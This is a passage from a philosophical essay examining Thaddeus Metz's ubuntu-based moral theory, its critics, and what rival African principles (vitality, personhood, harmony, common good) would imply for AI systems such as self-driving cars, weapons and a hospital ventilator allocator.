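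Oyowe argues that if the man's freedom always comes before harmony, harmony has become a secondary value and the theory is a version of liberalism. If harmony comes first, the man has rights only when his neighbours can tolerate them. If freedom and harmony are equally important, there are equally good reasons for protecting him and for restricting him, and the theory gives no guidance. Metz could decide case by case, but Oyowe thinks he would then need some higher value to decide with, which might not be harmony. Metz restates the objection as a dilemma in which his theory can either account for human rights or count as communitarian, but not both.

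Oyowe himself thinks that only a more fundamental right can justify limiting a right. Suppose an employer installs a system to monitor staff e-mail. If we stop him because the staff have a right to privacy, we limit one right for the sake of another, whereas stopping him to improve the mood in the office treats his right as valuable only when it helps people get along. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, also questions Metz's attempt to ground human rights on a single value.

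Metz (2014) replies that he has only one value, the capacity for communal relationship, and so never had two to balance. People are to respect this capacity, not promote it. Being friendly includes coordinating with others instead of subordinating them, so respecting the capacity includes leaving people free. Locking the gay man in a cell for decades would violate his rights, because it would stunt his capacity and treat him in a very unfriendly way when he has not treated anyone else that way.

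This answers the dilemma as Oyowe poses it, because the neighbours' displeasure is no longer something to be weighed. But the reply assumes that the man has not been unfriendly, which his neighbours may dispute. They could say that he has set himself apart and rejected their customs, and they could cite Metz's own intuitions about customs and about remaining single and childless. To protect the man, Metz has to rely on proportionality and argue that even if keeping aloof from a custom were slightly unfriendly, it could never justify prison. It is less clear what the theory implies about smaller penalties, such as neighbours no longer inviting him to weddings. Two people's capacities to commune can also conflict, so having a single value doesn't by itself guarantee a verdict.

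Oyowe also doubts that the theory is still communitarian. He argues that if a person's dignity rests on a capacity she may never have used, she seems to stand outside the community and choose whether to join it. Metz replies that his claim is about what makes people valuable, not how they come to exist. He adds that no serious liberal denies that babies need others to raise them, so dependence on a community can't be what separates communitarians from liberals. He calls his view communitarian because it locates basic value in an ability to relate to others, and because he draws it from the beliefs and practices of many African societies.

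Oyowe's suspicion that Metz's account of dignity depends heavily on freedom has more merit. Metz says that communal relationships are valuable partly because people come together of their own accord, which suggests that the capacity to commune includes the capacity to choose. Metz had answered earlier that the two capacities are still different, since people make many free choices that have nothing to do with identity or solidarity. That is true, but his account of dignity is still closer to Kant's than the contrast between relating and choosing would suggest.

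### Four objections to machines that maximize utility

Metz extended his opposition to maximizing to AI in *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, a chapter in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He took the dominant proposal at the time to be the utilitarian one that designers should program a system to do whatever can be expected to produce the best balance of good over bad for human beings in the long run. He sees why this attracts designers, since it treats everyone's welfare as equally important, it resembles how many people make everyday decisions, and programmers can hope to quantify it. He regards the machines as tools, so the duties he discusses belong to the people who build and deploy them.

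In this chapter, Metz argues from values widespread in sub-Saharan Africa rather than from his own principle. He says that a specific account of what gives people dignity is "unnecessary" for his purpose. African thinkers have usually based dignity on vital force or on membership of a community. If people have a dignity that deserves respect, whatever its basis, nobody may treat them merely as a means to the greater good. Readers who reject Metz's theory can therefore still accept the argument, but the capacity to commune plays no part in its verdicts.

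Metz takes his example of a conflict between dignity and utility from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. A mob is angry about an apparent crime and will beat and kill two innocent people unless the sheriff frames and executes one. Utilitarians usually reply that the real criminal would remain free and that people would lose faith in the courts once they found out. Metz blocks this reply by changing the case so that there was no crime, the sheriff cannot convince the mob of that in time, and nobody will ever discover what he did. Utilitarianism then requires the sheriff to kill an innocent person, which respect for human dignity forbids.

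Metz next considers two cases involving a self-driving car. In the first, the car is heading for two pedestrians and can swerve so that it hits only one. Swerving seems right, which appears to support utilitarianism. In the second, the car is carrying two critically injured passengers and can get them to hospital in time only by running down a pedestrian. One person would again die and two would live, but Metz holds that the pedestrian's right to life forbids this, so saving the greater number cannot be what made the swerve right.

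Most readers will probably agree with both verdicts, but a programmer needs to know how the two cases differ. The ban on using people merely as a means doesn't obviously distinguish them, since the pedestrian is in the way and his death is of no use to the passengers. A better explanation may be that the swerving car endangers somebody whichever way it goes, while the car bound for hospital would put a new person in danger to save people who are already hurt. Metz doesn't give this or any other explanation. His 2011 rule would not help much either, because it protects people who haven't been unfriendly, and nobody on the road has been unfriendly in either case. Applied strictly, the rule might even forbid the swerve.

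Metz also appeals to the rights of groups. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African governments adopted in 1981, gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including a right to resist domination. Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people and making them mine minerals for economies overseas. If enough people abroad benefited, utilitarianism could permit the slavery and forbid resistance to it. An automated weapon built to maximize utility would then fight on the side of the enslavers. Metz thinks a morally justified weapon would help the people who rose up, however many people benefited from the slavery.

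He leaves open whether peoples have rights of their own or whether these are really the rights of their members. The case gives little reason to believe in group rights, because the wrong done to each enslaved miner is enough to explain the verdict. Metz's own principle would explain it too, since the enslavers are extremely unfriendly and the weapon counteracts this. The principle would also require the force to be necessary and proportionate, which "regardless of the numbers" leaves out. It would not settle how the designer should treat foreign consumers who benefit from the minerals without knowing where they come from.

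Metz also objects that utilitarians cannot explain why family comes first. He returns to the choice between saving your mother and saving a stranger, which a utilitarian would settle by flipping a coin if the outcomes were equally good. He wants robots in homes and hospitals to respect priorities of this kind. He notes that African ethics also has an impartial side, which he sees in the tradition of welcoming strangers to a village.

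Metz's last objection concerns self-sacrifice. A utilitarian has to count her own welfare as much as anyone else's, so she may not help others when helping herself would do more good. Suppose a mother and son are both hungry, and a portion of food would do the mother slightly more good. Surely she may still give it to her son. Likewise, if a vicious dog is chasing you and a young woman you don't know, you may draw it towards yourself even if you have more to lose. Metz infers that a senior officer may set a weapons system to give his own life less weight than the lives of two other soldiers, even if the world would be marginally better off if he survived. This is less convincing than the case of the mother. The officer's survival may be worth more precisely because other soldiers depend on him, and in that case he would be sacrificing their interests as well as his own.

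Metz says his objections to maximizing utility apply with similar force to theories that maximize some objective good, at least if they count everyone impartially. A machine that maximized communal relationships would therefore be no safer for the pedestrian than one that maximized pleasure. However, only some of the objections are distinctively African. Metz accepts that Kantians already believe in human dignity and allow self-sacrifice, so a machine that followed Kant would at most conflict with group rights and the priority of family. A designer could also read the objections as limits on what a system may do while it optimizes for something else.

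### Pursuing good outcomes together

Metz's chapter is about act-utilitarianism, which assesses each act by its own results. He set aside rule-utilitarianism, which assesses acts by rules that would do the most good, because it had been much less influential in AI circles. He believed that many of his objections applied to it too, but said that showing this would take extra work. Woodard has since sketched a similar, indirect theory using Metz's account of communal relationship.

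The theory is a form of collective consequentialism. On this view, people pursue good outcomes together as well as individually, and someone can have a reason to play her part in a valuable practice even when her own act makes little difference. Woodard suggests that communal relationships are valuable at least partly because they are a powerful cause of well-being. A person who gets rich through selfish dealings does something pro tanto wrong, because acting from selfish motives undermines these relationships. That is a reason against acting selfishly even when doing so does more good overall.

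Metz had considered an indirect theory of this kind in his book and rejected it. He argued that we greet an elder partly out of respect, not just because everyone would be happier if people routinely greeted each other. Woodard replies that the theory can accommodate this. The reason to greet her is to take part in a practice of respecting people, and well-being explains only why the practice is worth having. Metz also objected that nothing like this theory appears in African philosophy. Woodard defers to others on that, but points out that the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye repeatedly describes patterns of behaviour, and not only single acts, as good or bad. Metz's own idea of thinking as a "we" also seems to fit this kind of theory.

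If Woodard's theory were right, many of the verdicts could stay the same. The sheriff would have a reason to uphold the practice of not framing innocent people, even when breaking it in secret would save a life. A designer who sets the rules for a fleet of cars would think about what streets would be like if any car with an injured passenger might run people down. Woodard's question about toxic relationships would also be easy to answer, since these relationships make people's lives worse.

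However, the capacity to commune would no longer be the highest value, and every protection would depend on how it benefits people. Woodard accepts this for greetings. He says that if we discovered the practice generally made people worse off, we might well conclude that we should reform or stop it. That seems reasonable for greetings, but less so for the rule against executing innocent people.

The case of the enslaved miners shows the difference most clearly, because slavery is itself a practice. A collective consequentialist assesses practices instead of single acts, but if she simply adds up well-being, she must still accept the slavery when enough people overseas gain from the miners' labour. She could avoid this conclusion by adopting Gyekye's idea of the common good, a good that every individual shares rather than a sum of separate benefits. Slavery could not serve such a good, because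 the miners would have no share in it.

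## Rival principles built on vitality, personhood, harmony and the common good

Gyekye is one of several African thinkers whose writings suggest a principle of right action different from Metz's. Few of them wrote mainly to state such a principle, so readers often have to infer it from remarks about what a people values. Metz does this in his chapter for Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), a revision of his 2007 article. He finds six competing principles in the literature and tests each against twelve intuitions, an earlier version of the later list of sixteen. He thinks it odd that the most common interpretations of a communal ethic base morality on something within the individual, such as her life, her well-being or her self-realization.

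### Vital force

Believers in vital force traditionally rank plants, animals, people, ancestors and God in ascending order. Placide Tempels, a Belgian missionary in the Congo, put vital force at the centre of his *Bantu Philosophy* (English translation 1959). He reported that people can strengthen or weaken one another's force, and that the eldest member of a community should reinforce the life of everyone in it. Critics have accused Tempels of racist intentions and of attributing a single philosophy to all Africans, but the idea does not depend on him. Magesa's (1997) study of African religion includes chapters on "Transmitting the Vital Force" and "The Enemies of Life". Godfrey Onah calls the promotion of life the "determinant principle of African traditional morality", and Metz finds a similar view in the theologian Bénézet Bujo.

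Attoe and Chimakonam (2025) give the most exact version of the rule in *The notion of vitality in African philosophy of religion*. They propose that an act is acceptable insofar as it increases one's vitality, and wrong insofar as it diminishes one's own vitality or anyone else's, except in necessary self-defence. The exception covers only defence against harm that people are actually causing. A surgeon therefore can't use it to justify killing one patient for his organs to save others, presumably because the disease threatening them is not an attack.

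This rule is attractive because it explains a great deal with one value. Under it, murder is a terrible wrong because it ends a life, and health, children and mutual help matter because they strengthen life. The rule also provides a single scale for comparing a person, a goat and a tree.

Metz objects that lying and breaking promises are wrong even when they don't impair anyone's life. Onah could answer that people need a harmonious community to live, and that lies undermine it. Metz accepts this for small societies that hunt and farm together, but a modern city survives many lies, and they still seem wrong.

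Vitalists have a better answer in Tempels's own account. He reported that the Bantu severely condemn envy, slander and even false praise, and that they may ask someone who gives way to hatred, "Do you want to kill me?" On this view hostility is already an attack on life. A secular vitalist can say something similar by appealing to liveliness, a secular version of vitality that Metz himself constructed, which includes health, creativity, courage and confidence. A lie that leaves a woman insecure and submissive directly reduces her liveliness. Attoe and Chimakonam suggest that evil intentions corrupt the vitality of the person who has them. That would explain why a lie is wrong even if she never discovers it and it does her no harm, but it comes close to defining vitality as whatever immoral people lose.

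Metz also objects that a rule to maximize one's own liveliness would not permit a father to die for his children. Attoe and Chimakonam reply with the example of Steve Biko, the anti-apartheid activist who died after police tortured him. They argue that Biko's ties to other oppressed people meant that harm to them also harmed him, so his resistance counts as self-defence. They expect some readers to find this weak, and they add that a person may share his vitality with others, as Tempels's elder does. This second reply seems more promising, because the father would count his children's vitality as well as his own. But the rule would need a way to weigh one person's vitality against another's.

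A designer who chose vitality as the basic value would also need to specify what people should do with it. Attoe and Chimakonam report that Molefe distinguishes between maximizing vitality, honouring it, and acquiring more of it by perfecting one's own character.

### Becoming a person

Many writers interpret "a person is a person through other persons" as a call to perfect oneself. As Metz states their rule, an act is right just insofar as it realizes the agent's own nature as a social being through positive relationships with others. He thinks this is probably the dominant interpretation of African ethics. Augustine Shutte writes that "our deepest moral obligation is to become more fully human", by which he means entering more deeply into community. Mogobe Ramose similarly holds that people must become human beings by recognizing the humanity of others. Ifeanyi Menkiti argues that people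 achieve personhood and can fail to achieve it. According to Mofolo's *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, Menkiti takes ubuntu to exclude acts that dehumanize oneself or others, such as suicide and theft.

This rule fits the maxim better than any of its rivals. It also gives people a reason to be moral, since their own lives go better when they become better people. It excludes selfishness because they can become better people only by caring about others. In his short introduction to ubuntu, Metz makes a similar ideal of self-realization appealing and compares it with Aristotle's view of virtue and the good life.

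As a theory of right action, however, the self-realization principle has surprising implications. Suppose a woman will die without a new kidney and nobody will give her one. If she dies, she can never relate to anyone again, so killing a stranger for his kidney might maximize her self-realization over a lifetime. A defender can rule this out by adding a ban on violating rights. Metz then asks how the principle could permit her to die for her child, which would also end her self-realization. The defender might answer that such a death would express her social nature more intensely than many more years of life could. Metz doubts this is always true but grants it for the sake of argument.

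Metz raises a different objection, about why acts are right. Suppose Themba pulls a drowning girl out of a river. On the personhood theory, the rescue is ultimately justified because it makes Themba a better person. The theory doesn't require him to think about his character as he jumps in, but its explanation still seems wrong. Metz thinks the rescue is right at least partly because it is good for the girl.

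A personhood theorist could reply that the rescue improves Themba only because he is responding to the girl's need, so her need is part of the explanation. This makes the theory more believable, but it also makes self-perfection less fundamental. If the girl's need gives Themba a reason to jump in regardless of what the rescue does for his character, then the theory describes what good people are like, and something else must explain which acts are right.

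### Harmony as the greatest good

Desmond Tutu finds the basic value in relationships instead. "Social harmony is for us the *summum bonum*—the greatest good," he writes, and he wants people to avoid anything that undermines it, including resentment, revenge and aggressive competition. Metz's 2007 rule that right acts produce harmony and reduce discord comes from this view. Metz considers it the most promising of the six rules he found, and he developed his own theory from it.

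Tutu's rule explains why people might prefer reconciliation to retribution, or a shared custom to a more efficient private arrangement, even if nobody ends up healthier or richer. It also has some support from the anthropologist George Silberbauer, who found that the G/wi people of Botswana valued harmonious relationships as an end in themselves and often gave them as their ultimate reason for acting.

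A harmful act may produce more harmony than it destroys, and Oyowe notes that Metz added a constraint to his own theory for this reason. Secret wrongs raise a related problem. The Kenyan scholar John Mbiti wrote that, in the traditional outlook he studied, an act is not evil if it damages no relationship and nobody discovers the breach of custom. On this view, a man who conceals an affair perfectly has done nothing wrong.

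Tutu's defenders can reply that harmony means more than the absence of quarrels. If it includes goodwill and a shared life, the man who deceives his wife has already damaged his marriage, even if she is content. Tutu's work as chair of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission also gives little reason to think he valued quiet above truth. Metz adds that Tutu, or at least his biographer Michael Battle, accepts some restrictions on how people may pursue harmony. The broader definition of harmony explains why the deception is wrong, but the principle still needs an explicit restriction to forbid the surgeon from killing one patient to save several.

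Even with restrictions, Tutu's formula is far from complete. Suppose Nomsa can spend December either making up with her sister or chairing talks that would reconcile two villages to which she has no ties. The talks would create more harmony, but she would not be part of it. Metz leaves open how the theory should settle this kind of choice, and whether an agent should favour insiders when outsiders would gain more. He is also unsure whether someone acts rightly if she reasonably expects to produce harmony but fails. A designer would have to answer these questions before a machine could apply the rule.

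### The common good and sympathetic impartiality

Gyekye writes of the Akan of Ghana that "the good is identical with the welfare of the society", in a passage that Metz quotes in *Developing African Political Philosophy*. Gyekye's rule is to promote the common good, which consists of what every person needs to function in society, without violating anyone's rights. In his chapter for Okyere-Manu, Metz notes that Gyekye requires people to do all they can for the common good and recognizes no point at which helping becomes optional.

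Gyekye's theory combines two common convictions, that morality is about making lives go better and that there are some things nobody may do to an individual for that purpose. A utilitarian struggles to explain why it is wrong to steal from someone who will never notice, if the thief would put the money to better use. Gyekye can say that the theft violates the owner's rights.

Metz calls this combination of welfare and rights ad hoc, but he mainly objects that it leaves too many wrongs unexplained. Woodard reports that Metz claims Gyekye cannot explain five of the sixteen intuitions, including those about large inequalities, greeting people and taking part in customs. For example, once everybody has enough food, housing and schooling, a billionaire's fortune need not deprive anyone of the common good. Similarly, an elder whose neighbour walks past without greeting her still has everything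 she needs. In his earlier work, Metz also says that markets and unconventional behaviour often raise the quality of life more than cooperation and tradition do.

Woodard's collective version of the theory could treat large inequalities and contempt for customs as it treats selfish dealings, as threats to relationships that improve people's lives. A more direct reply draws on Gyekye's passage about the Akan, where he says that good behaviour helps bring about "well-being and social harmony". If harmony is part of the good, a man who refuses to attend any of his neighbours' funerals damages the common good even if they are well fed. But Gyekye would then have two goods to weigh and need to say how much well-being a community should give up for the sake of its customs.

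He also leaves some doubt about whose good counts. He defines the common good as one that all human beings share, "at least those embraced within a community". But in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *African Ethics*, he writes that African moral maxims apply to all human societies. A designer would need to know whether a foreign visitor's needs count as much as a resident's.

Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, also regards human well-being as the goal of morality, but he wants people to reach it by harmonizing their interests. This requires sympathetic impartiality. An agent should imagine herself in the place of each person her act affects, and treat that person's interests as she would want others to treat her own. Wiredu associates this with the Golden Rule. The idea is easy to teach and appeals to people in nearly every culture.

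Metz groups Wiredu with the passages where Gyekye puts less weight on rights, and objects that a concern for well-being alone can't explain why secret discrimination is wrong. This seems unfair to sympathetic impartiality, which requires an employer who secretly rejects applicants because of their race to imagine being one of them. He would surely object to being treated that way, even if he never found out. Metz's complaint that the Golden Rule is indeterminate when somebody has to bear a burden is harder to answer. A magistrate who imagines being the prisoner will want to go free, and when she imagines being his victim she will want him locked up. Sympathy helps her understand both, and impartiality stops her from favouring a friend, but she still has to decide whose wish to follow.

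### Three verdicts on euthanasia

The choice of a basic value can change what people ought to do. Metz remarks that the verdict on euthanasia depends on what dignity consists in, and two cases support this.

A woman with motor neurone disease is in severe pain, has a clear mind, and asks her doctor for a lethal injection. If her dignity lies in being alive, the doctor must presumably refuse. If it lies in her autonomy, her request is a strong reason to agree, though a strict Kantian might object that the injection would destroy her ability to choose anything else. If it lies in her capacity to love and be loved, then while she can still enjoy her sons' company, killing her would destroy something of the highest value. This objection is weaker if the pain has permanently left her unable to attend to anyone.

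If a man is in a permanent coma and never said what he would want, the view based on being alive still forbids killing him. Attoe and Chimakonam suggest that a traditional vitalist could agree, because a person in a coma retains some of the Godlike vitality that human beings have. On the autonomy view, there is no request to respect and perhaps no autonomy left to protect. To apply the remaining view, a doctor would need to know whether being loved is enough, since the man cannot love his daughter but she can still love him. Each view is reasonably clear, and a hospital could base a policy on any of them, but the policies would be very different.

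### One ventilator and three patients

The choice of principle matters just as much for an AI system that allocates life support. The following case is an illustration, and its verdicts are inferences from the rules, not the philosophers' own judgements.

A hospital has one free ventilator, and its AI system has to recommend who should get it. Bongani is 25 and has the best chance of recovery, but he lives alone and has fallen out with his relatives. Mrs Khumalo is 67 and has kept two feuding families at peace for years. Lerato is 45 and is the only engineer who can keep the district's water plant running. The two women have the same chance of recovery, somewhat lower than Bongani's.

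A system that tried to preserve as much vitality as possible in these three patients would probably choose Bongani, who can expect the most years of vigorous life. But if it also counted their effects on other people's vitality, it might choose Lerato, because thousands of people need clean water to stay healthy. A traditional vitalist might prefer Mrs Khumalo, since elders strengthen the people around them. Attoe and Chimakonam suggest that someone like Nelson Mandela has more vitality than most people, and so a higher degree of dignity, although every living human has a basic dignity. The designer would have to know whether only basic dignity should count in allocating ventilators.

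The personhood rule does not clearly determine who should get the ventilator. It requires agents to perfect themselves, so the doctors and designers would have to work out which choice a good person would make, which is the question they wanted to use the rule to settle. Because the rule is about how an agent should develop her own character, it does not follow that Mrs Khumalo has a stronger claim to treatment for having achieved the most as a person.

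Tutu's rule favours Mrs Khumalo, because the feud may resume if she dies. However, a system that promotes harmony could also reward threats. If Lerato's brothers threatened to attack the ward unless she got the ventilator, giving it to her might be the best way to prevent discord. The hospital would need a further restriction to stop the system from rewarding such threats.

Gyekye's rule seems to favour Lerato, since water is a very clear example of a common good. Individual rights might forbid the hospital to take a ventilator from somebody already using it, but they don't obviously give any of these three a stronger claim to the free one. Wiredu's sympathetic impartiality would stop the hospital from favouring an administrator's cousin, but all three patients want to live, so the result depends on how the designer applies the principle. If he imagines having an equal chance of being any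 of them, he will probably send the ventilator to Bongani, because that choice maximizes his own imagined chance of surviving. If he instead imagines being each patient in turn and takes every plea equally seriously, he may prefer to draw lots.

### Choosing between precise principles

A designer could make most of these rules precise enough to produce a verdict, for example by defining vitality as expected years of healthy life, or harmony as the number of lasting conflicts a decision prevents. The system's recommendations would then be predictable, and anyone could check whether it had followed its rule. But another designer who took ubuntu just as seriously could make a different rule equally precise and send the ventilator to a different patient. If ubuntu supports several determinate principles and gives no way to choose between them, it is determinate only where those principles agree.

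Metz chooses between principles by asking which one best explains the intuitions on his list. This is a reasonable method, but in the 2017 chapter he claims only that it shows which African theory has the best support from certain African intuitions, and explicitly does not claim that the theory is true. The method also becomes less useful as the rival theories improve and each explains more of the list. A vitalist who counts confidence as part of vitality can explain why lying is wrong, and a follower of Gyekye who counts harmony as part of the common good can explain why people should attend funerals. Yet these theories may still imply different decisions about the ventilator.

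Woodard thinks being able to show now which theory is best matters less than Metz supposes. Secular moral philosophy is young, and philosophers outside Africa have neglected African ideas, so it may be wise to consider more theories before trying to decide between them. This is good advice for philosophers, but a hospital about to switch on its AI system can't delay the decision.

The hospital could begin with the cases on which the principles agree. None of them gives a good reason to sell the ventilator to the highest bidder, or to leave it unused because the staff dislike all three patients. For harder cases, the hospital could estimate how likely each principle is to be correct and look for the recommendation that does best overall. But it would then have to compare a year of Bongani's life with a year of peace between two families, and none of the five principles provides a common unit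 for the comparison.

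## The case that theory distorts ubuntu as a lived practice

The hospital has to choose between five principles only because philosophers turned ubuntu into principles. Some critics think this was a mistake. They regard ubuntu as something people do together in particular settings, and they doubt that a rule extracted from it is still ubuntu. They disagree about whether what is lost is religion, the meaning of the word, cultural independence, or good judgement about the case at hand, so a reply to one complaint may not answer the others.

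### What happens at a *lekgotla*

In the earlier example of the boy who steals from his neighbour, everyone in the village, or at least the elected elders, would discuss the theft until they agreed on what to do. South Africans call this practice *lekgotla*. Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, gives it as an example of traditional ubuntu, along with *letsema*, in which people move from field to field and harvest their crops together.

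In an imagined meeting, an elder remembers that the neighbour once wrongly accused the boy's father of theft. An aunt mentions that the house has had little food since the winter. Somebody tells the boy that he is not behaving like a person. Somebody else says "a person is a person through other persons" to the neighbour, who has been demanding a beating. In the end the boy apologizes and agrees to work in the neighbour's field, and the two families share a meal.

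The elders know the families, so they bring up facts that a stranger would not think to ask about. The maxim is as general as any philosopher's principle, but the speaker gives it a definite meaning by choosing whom to say it to and when. The meal shows everyone that the quarrel is over. Both families are also more likely to keep to the agreement because they took part in the discussion. Traditional rituals may also involve the dead. Mofolo describes wrongdoers who repent and appease their ancestors with sacrifices, and diviners who interpret the ancestors' messages.

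A written principle preserves little of this. It can entail a verdict once somebody has supplied the facts, but the elders' work was mostly finding out which facts mattered. If an official or an AI system applied a principle to the boy's file and sent the same settlement to both families, the terms would be just as fair, but nobody would have apologized or forgiven anyone.

This is a strong reason not to replace the practice with a principle, but it doesn't show that the principle is false. Metz could say that the meeting was a good way to settle the matter because people attended to one another and coordinated instead of giving orders. The practice can also go wrong. If the elders are all men and won't let the boy's mother speak, she needs a standard that doesn't depend on who took part in the meeting to criticize what they agree on.

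Some African philosophers make the bolder claim that people can determine the moral value of an act only within its context. Mofolo takes this principle of contextuality from Chimakonam and Cordeiro-Rodrigues. In his example, the sanctity of life normally counts against abortion, but a doctor may end a pregnancy that endangers the woman's life. A written rule could easily include that exception. Written principles would fail only if the relevant features of context were too varied to state in advance. The old false accusation suggests that they may be, since nobody drafting a rule about theft would have thought of it. Metz can reply that his principle is abstract enough to explain why the accusation matters, since it was an unfriendly act, but the elders would still have to decide how much it matters.

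### Whether an African theory can leave out the ancestors

Mofolo writes that many Africans believe ancestors and deities carry God's messages and are therefore sources of moral guidance. He also reports Fainos Mangena's work on the Shona of Zimbabwe, among whom someone whose totem is the goat has a spiritual kinship with goats and may not eat or ridicule them. Metz's theory has trouble accounting for this duty. It might imply that a woman with this totem who eats goat wrongs her clan by setting herself apart from it, but her kinship with goats would then have nothing to do with the wrong.

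Mofolo thinks an African moral theory is incomplete without metaphysics. Yet he concludes that Metz left it out deliberately, to make the theory defensible both in Africa and elsewhere, and that the omission doesn't make religion irrelevant to African moral thought. Metz calls a theory African if it builds on ideas that have long been salient among black peoples in sub-Saharan Africa, even if people in China hold similar ideas.

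Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, compares Metz's theory to an interpretation of Thomas Aquinas that leaves out God. We would worry about such an interpretation, however brilliant it was. But a secular philosopher could still borrow Aquinas's account of courage and defend it on its merits, as long as she didn't claim that Aquinas would have been content with her version.

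Metz's main defence is that his theory is prescriptive, not a description of a culture. In his 2007 article, he sought a principle that sub-Saharan Africans "ought to believe", given other claims that they find less controversial. Given that aim, leaving out the ancestors counts against the theory's truth only if the ancestors exist or the theory needs them to explain something. The omission matters more when a government or company adopts the theory as *the* African view, because people who honour their ancestors could then fairly complain that nobody consulted them.

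Flikschuh thinks Metz does moral metaphysics himself, so she wonders whether he rejects only the African kind. He could answer that fewer people dispute the value of the capacity to love than dispute the existence of ancestors. That is surely true among philosophers in international journals, but a villager who consults her ancestors every week may find the idea of a "capacity to commune" stranger than the existence of ancestors.

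Allais raises a different objection, which Metz could not answer by restoring the ancestors to his theory. She accepts that he has given ubuntu clear content and made it plausible that ubuntu is an important value, but she denies that this one value explains what makes all actions right or wrong. She also doubts that a theory claiming it does is African in any significant sense. Saying that the theory is prescriptive doesn't answer her, because she finds it implausible as a prescription. If she is right, a hospital could still treat ubuntu as one value among several, but it would need some way to weigh ubuntu against the others.

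### Ubuntu as a word for character

The philosopher Mogobe Ramose objected in 2007 to Metz's self-described "strictly analytic methodology". Futter (2016), in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, supports the objection by applying the same method to *sophrosyne*, an ancient Greek ideal of, roughly, moderation or knowing one's limits.

He invents conversations between a visitor and a Spartan. The Spartan agrees that honouring one's parents is beautiful and stealing is not. The visitor infers that both judgements are about *sophrosyne*, but the Spartan disagrees, because theft is a matter of justice. In another conversation, the visitor tries to make him say that marrying is "right" and stealing "wrong". The Spartan refuses again, because he judges people by their virtues and has no general concept of rightness.

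Futter thinks Metz makes the visitor's mistakes. Metz brought judgements about everything from murder to marriage under one principle and called the result a theory of ubuntu. But if ubuntu is one virtue among several, some of these judgements have nothing to do with it. If "ubuntu" is a name for virtue as a whole, Metz can infer a theory of ubuntu from them, but he loses the distinctions between justice, wisdom and courage. Futter cites Christian Gade's interviews, in which South Africans connected ubuntu with kindness, forgiveness, empathy and compassion, which sounds like a fairly specific set of virtues. He also finds it odd that the literature on African ethics hardly mentions courage, given how highly the Zulu seem to have valued it in war.

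*Sophrosyne* also describes how someone acts more than which acts she performs. A young Spartan could show it by blushing, and nobody would call a blush right or wrong. If ubuntu is similar, a principle of right action will miss much of what people mean by the word. Metz's later work partly answers this point, since his account of communal relationship includes enjoyment, sympathy and motive. However, Metz now treats virtue and vice separately from right action, and Futter suspects this separation is foreign to the tradition. Futter cites Gyekye's remark that Southern Sotho has no direct equivalents of "ethics" or "morality".

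Futter's best argument concerns the personhood theory. Metz rejects that theory because its explanation of why Themba should rescue the drowning girl appeals to Themba's own improvement. But if the tradition does connect virtue with self-realization, Metz has criticized the tradition rather than interpreted it. Futter expects Metz to reply that he is building a theory from African commitments and may leave some out. In that case, Futter says, Metz can no longer claim that his theory has the best support from intuitions common in sub-Saharan Africa, and may end up with one in which neither Africans nor Westerners recognize themselves.

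The first of these consequences doesn't follow. People can be right that Themba should jump in but mistaken about why, so a theory may fit their judgements about cases while contradicting their explanations. But Futter also says that Metz never did an "ethical exegesis", a patient study of how people within the tradition understand its concepts, and so cannot know that the tradition lacks a good answer to his objection. This seems right, since the personhood theorist did have a fairly good answer about the girl's need.

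### The charge of cultural imperialism

Etieyibo takes his idea of cultural imperialism from W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) about black Americans' sense of always seeing themselves through the eyes of others. Etieyibo thinks African philosophy suffers something similar when it has to prove itself by Western standards. He calls anyone who judges other cultures by a supposedly superior Western outlook a "Western universalist", whether that person comes from Nigeria or Germany, and even if they intend no insult. He considers Metz a Western universalist of the kind he calls an "intellectual admirer".

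Etieyibo bases the charge on Metz's ban on killing one patient to save three, and writes that it would be unwarranted without the ban. Liberals put individual rights before the good of the community, while communitarians do the reverse, and Metz adds the ban to protect ubuntu from the accusation that it sacrifices individuals to the group. Etieyibo replies that ubuntu may not need protecting, and that if it is collectivist, "then let it be collectivist". He argues that people in the West also valued individual freedom less before the Enlightenment, and he sees no reason to suppose that the people who shaped ubuntu were infallible. He also cites Wiredu's warning that comparisons of African and Western thought should use similar periods.

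Etieyibo refreshingly doesn't need the tradition to be right about everything, but his argument depends on Metz's ban being foreign to ubuntu, and he says only that traditional communities *may* have put harmony first. Gyekye forbids violating rights for the sake of the common good, and Attoe and Chimakonam's vitality rule also forbids the surgeon to operate. Etieyibo could call these philosophers Western universalists too, but then no African's agreement with Metz could count against the charge. He also says that Metz's ban allows no exceptions, but Metz's 2011 article, which he quotes, permits deadly force against attackers.

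It is also not obvious that general principles are a Western speciality. Omotoso (2025) describes an important turn towards decolonising morality, which is the effort to decide what "good", "bad" and "duty" mean in the African context and on what general principles to apply them. Omotoso is more suspicious of the phrase "Africanising" morality, which suggests that somebody has to write Africa into it.

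Etieyibo repeated the charge in 2023. He objected to making African morality "less African" and called for an approach that recognizes different peoples' contributions to theory as equal. Metz replies by asking why anyone should believe that a people has nothing to learn about right and wrong from the rest of the world. He thinks only relativism could justify that belief, and that relativists refute themselves by presenting their own view as true for everybody. In his view, every long-standing tradition has some insight into morality and some gaps that others might fill. He has also argued that the West should become "less Western", so he thinks it is unfair to call an exchange that runs in both directions "imperialism".

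This is a good answer to someone who thinks African ethics is beyond criticism, but Etieyibo doesn't hold that view, since he said in 2016 that its makers were fallible. His better complaint is about who sets the test. Metz drops judgements that he expects a global audience of contemporary philosophers to reject, and Western-trained philosophers have a large say in that audience. The exchange is even only if African judgements sometimes prevail where this audience is inclined to disagree. Metz keeps some such judgements on his list, including the one about remaining single and childless, so his reply partly meets the charge. Critics can still ask why he keeps this one and drops the approval of different schooling for boys and girls.

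### Common ground and decisions in context

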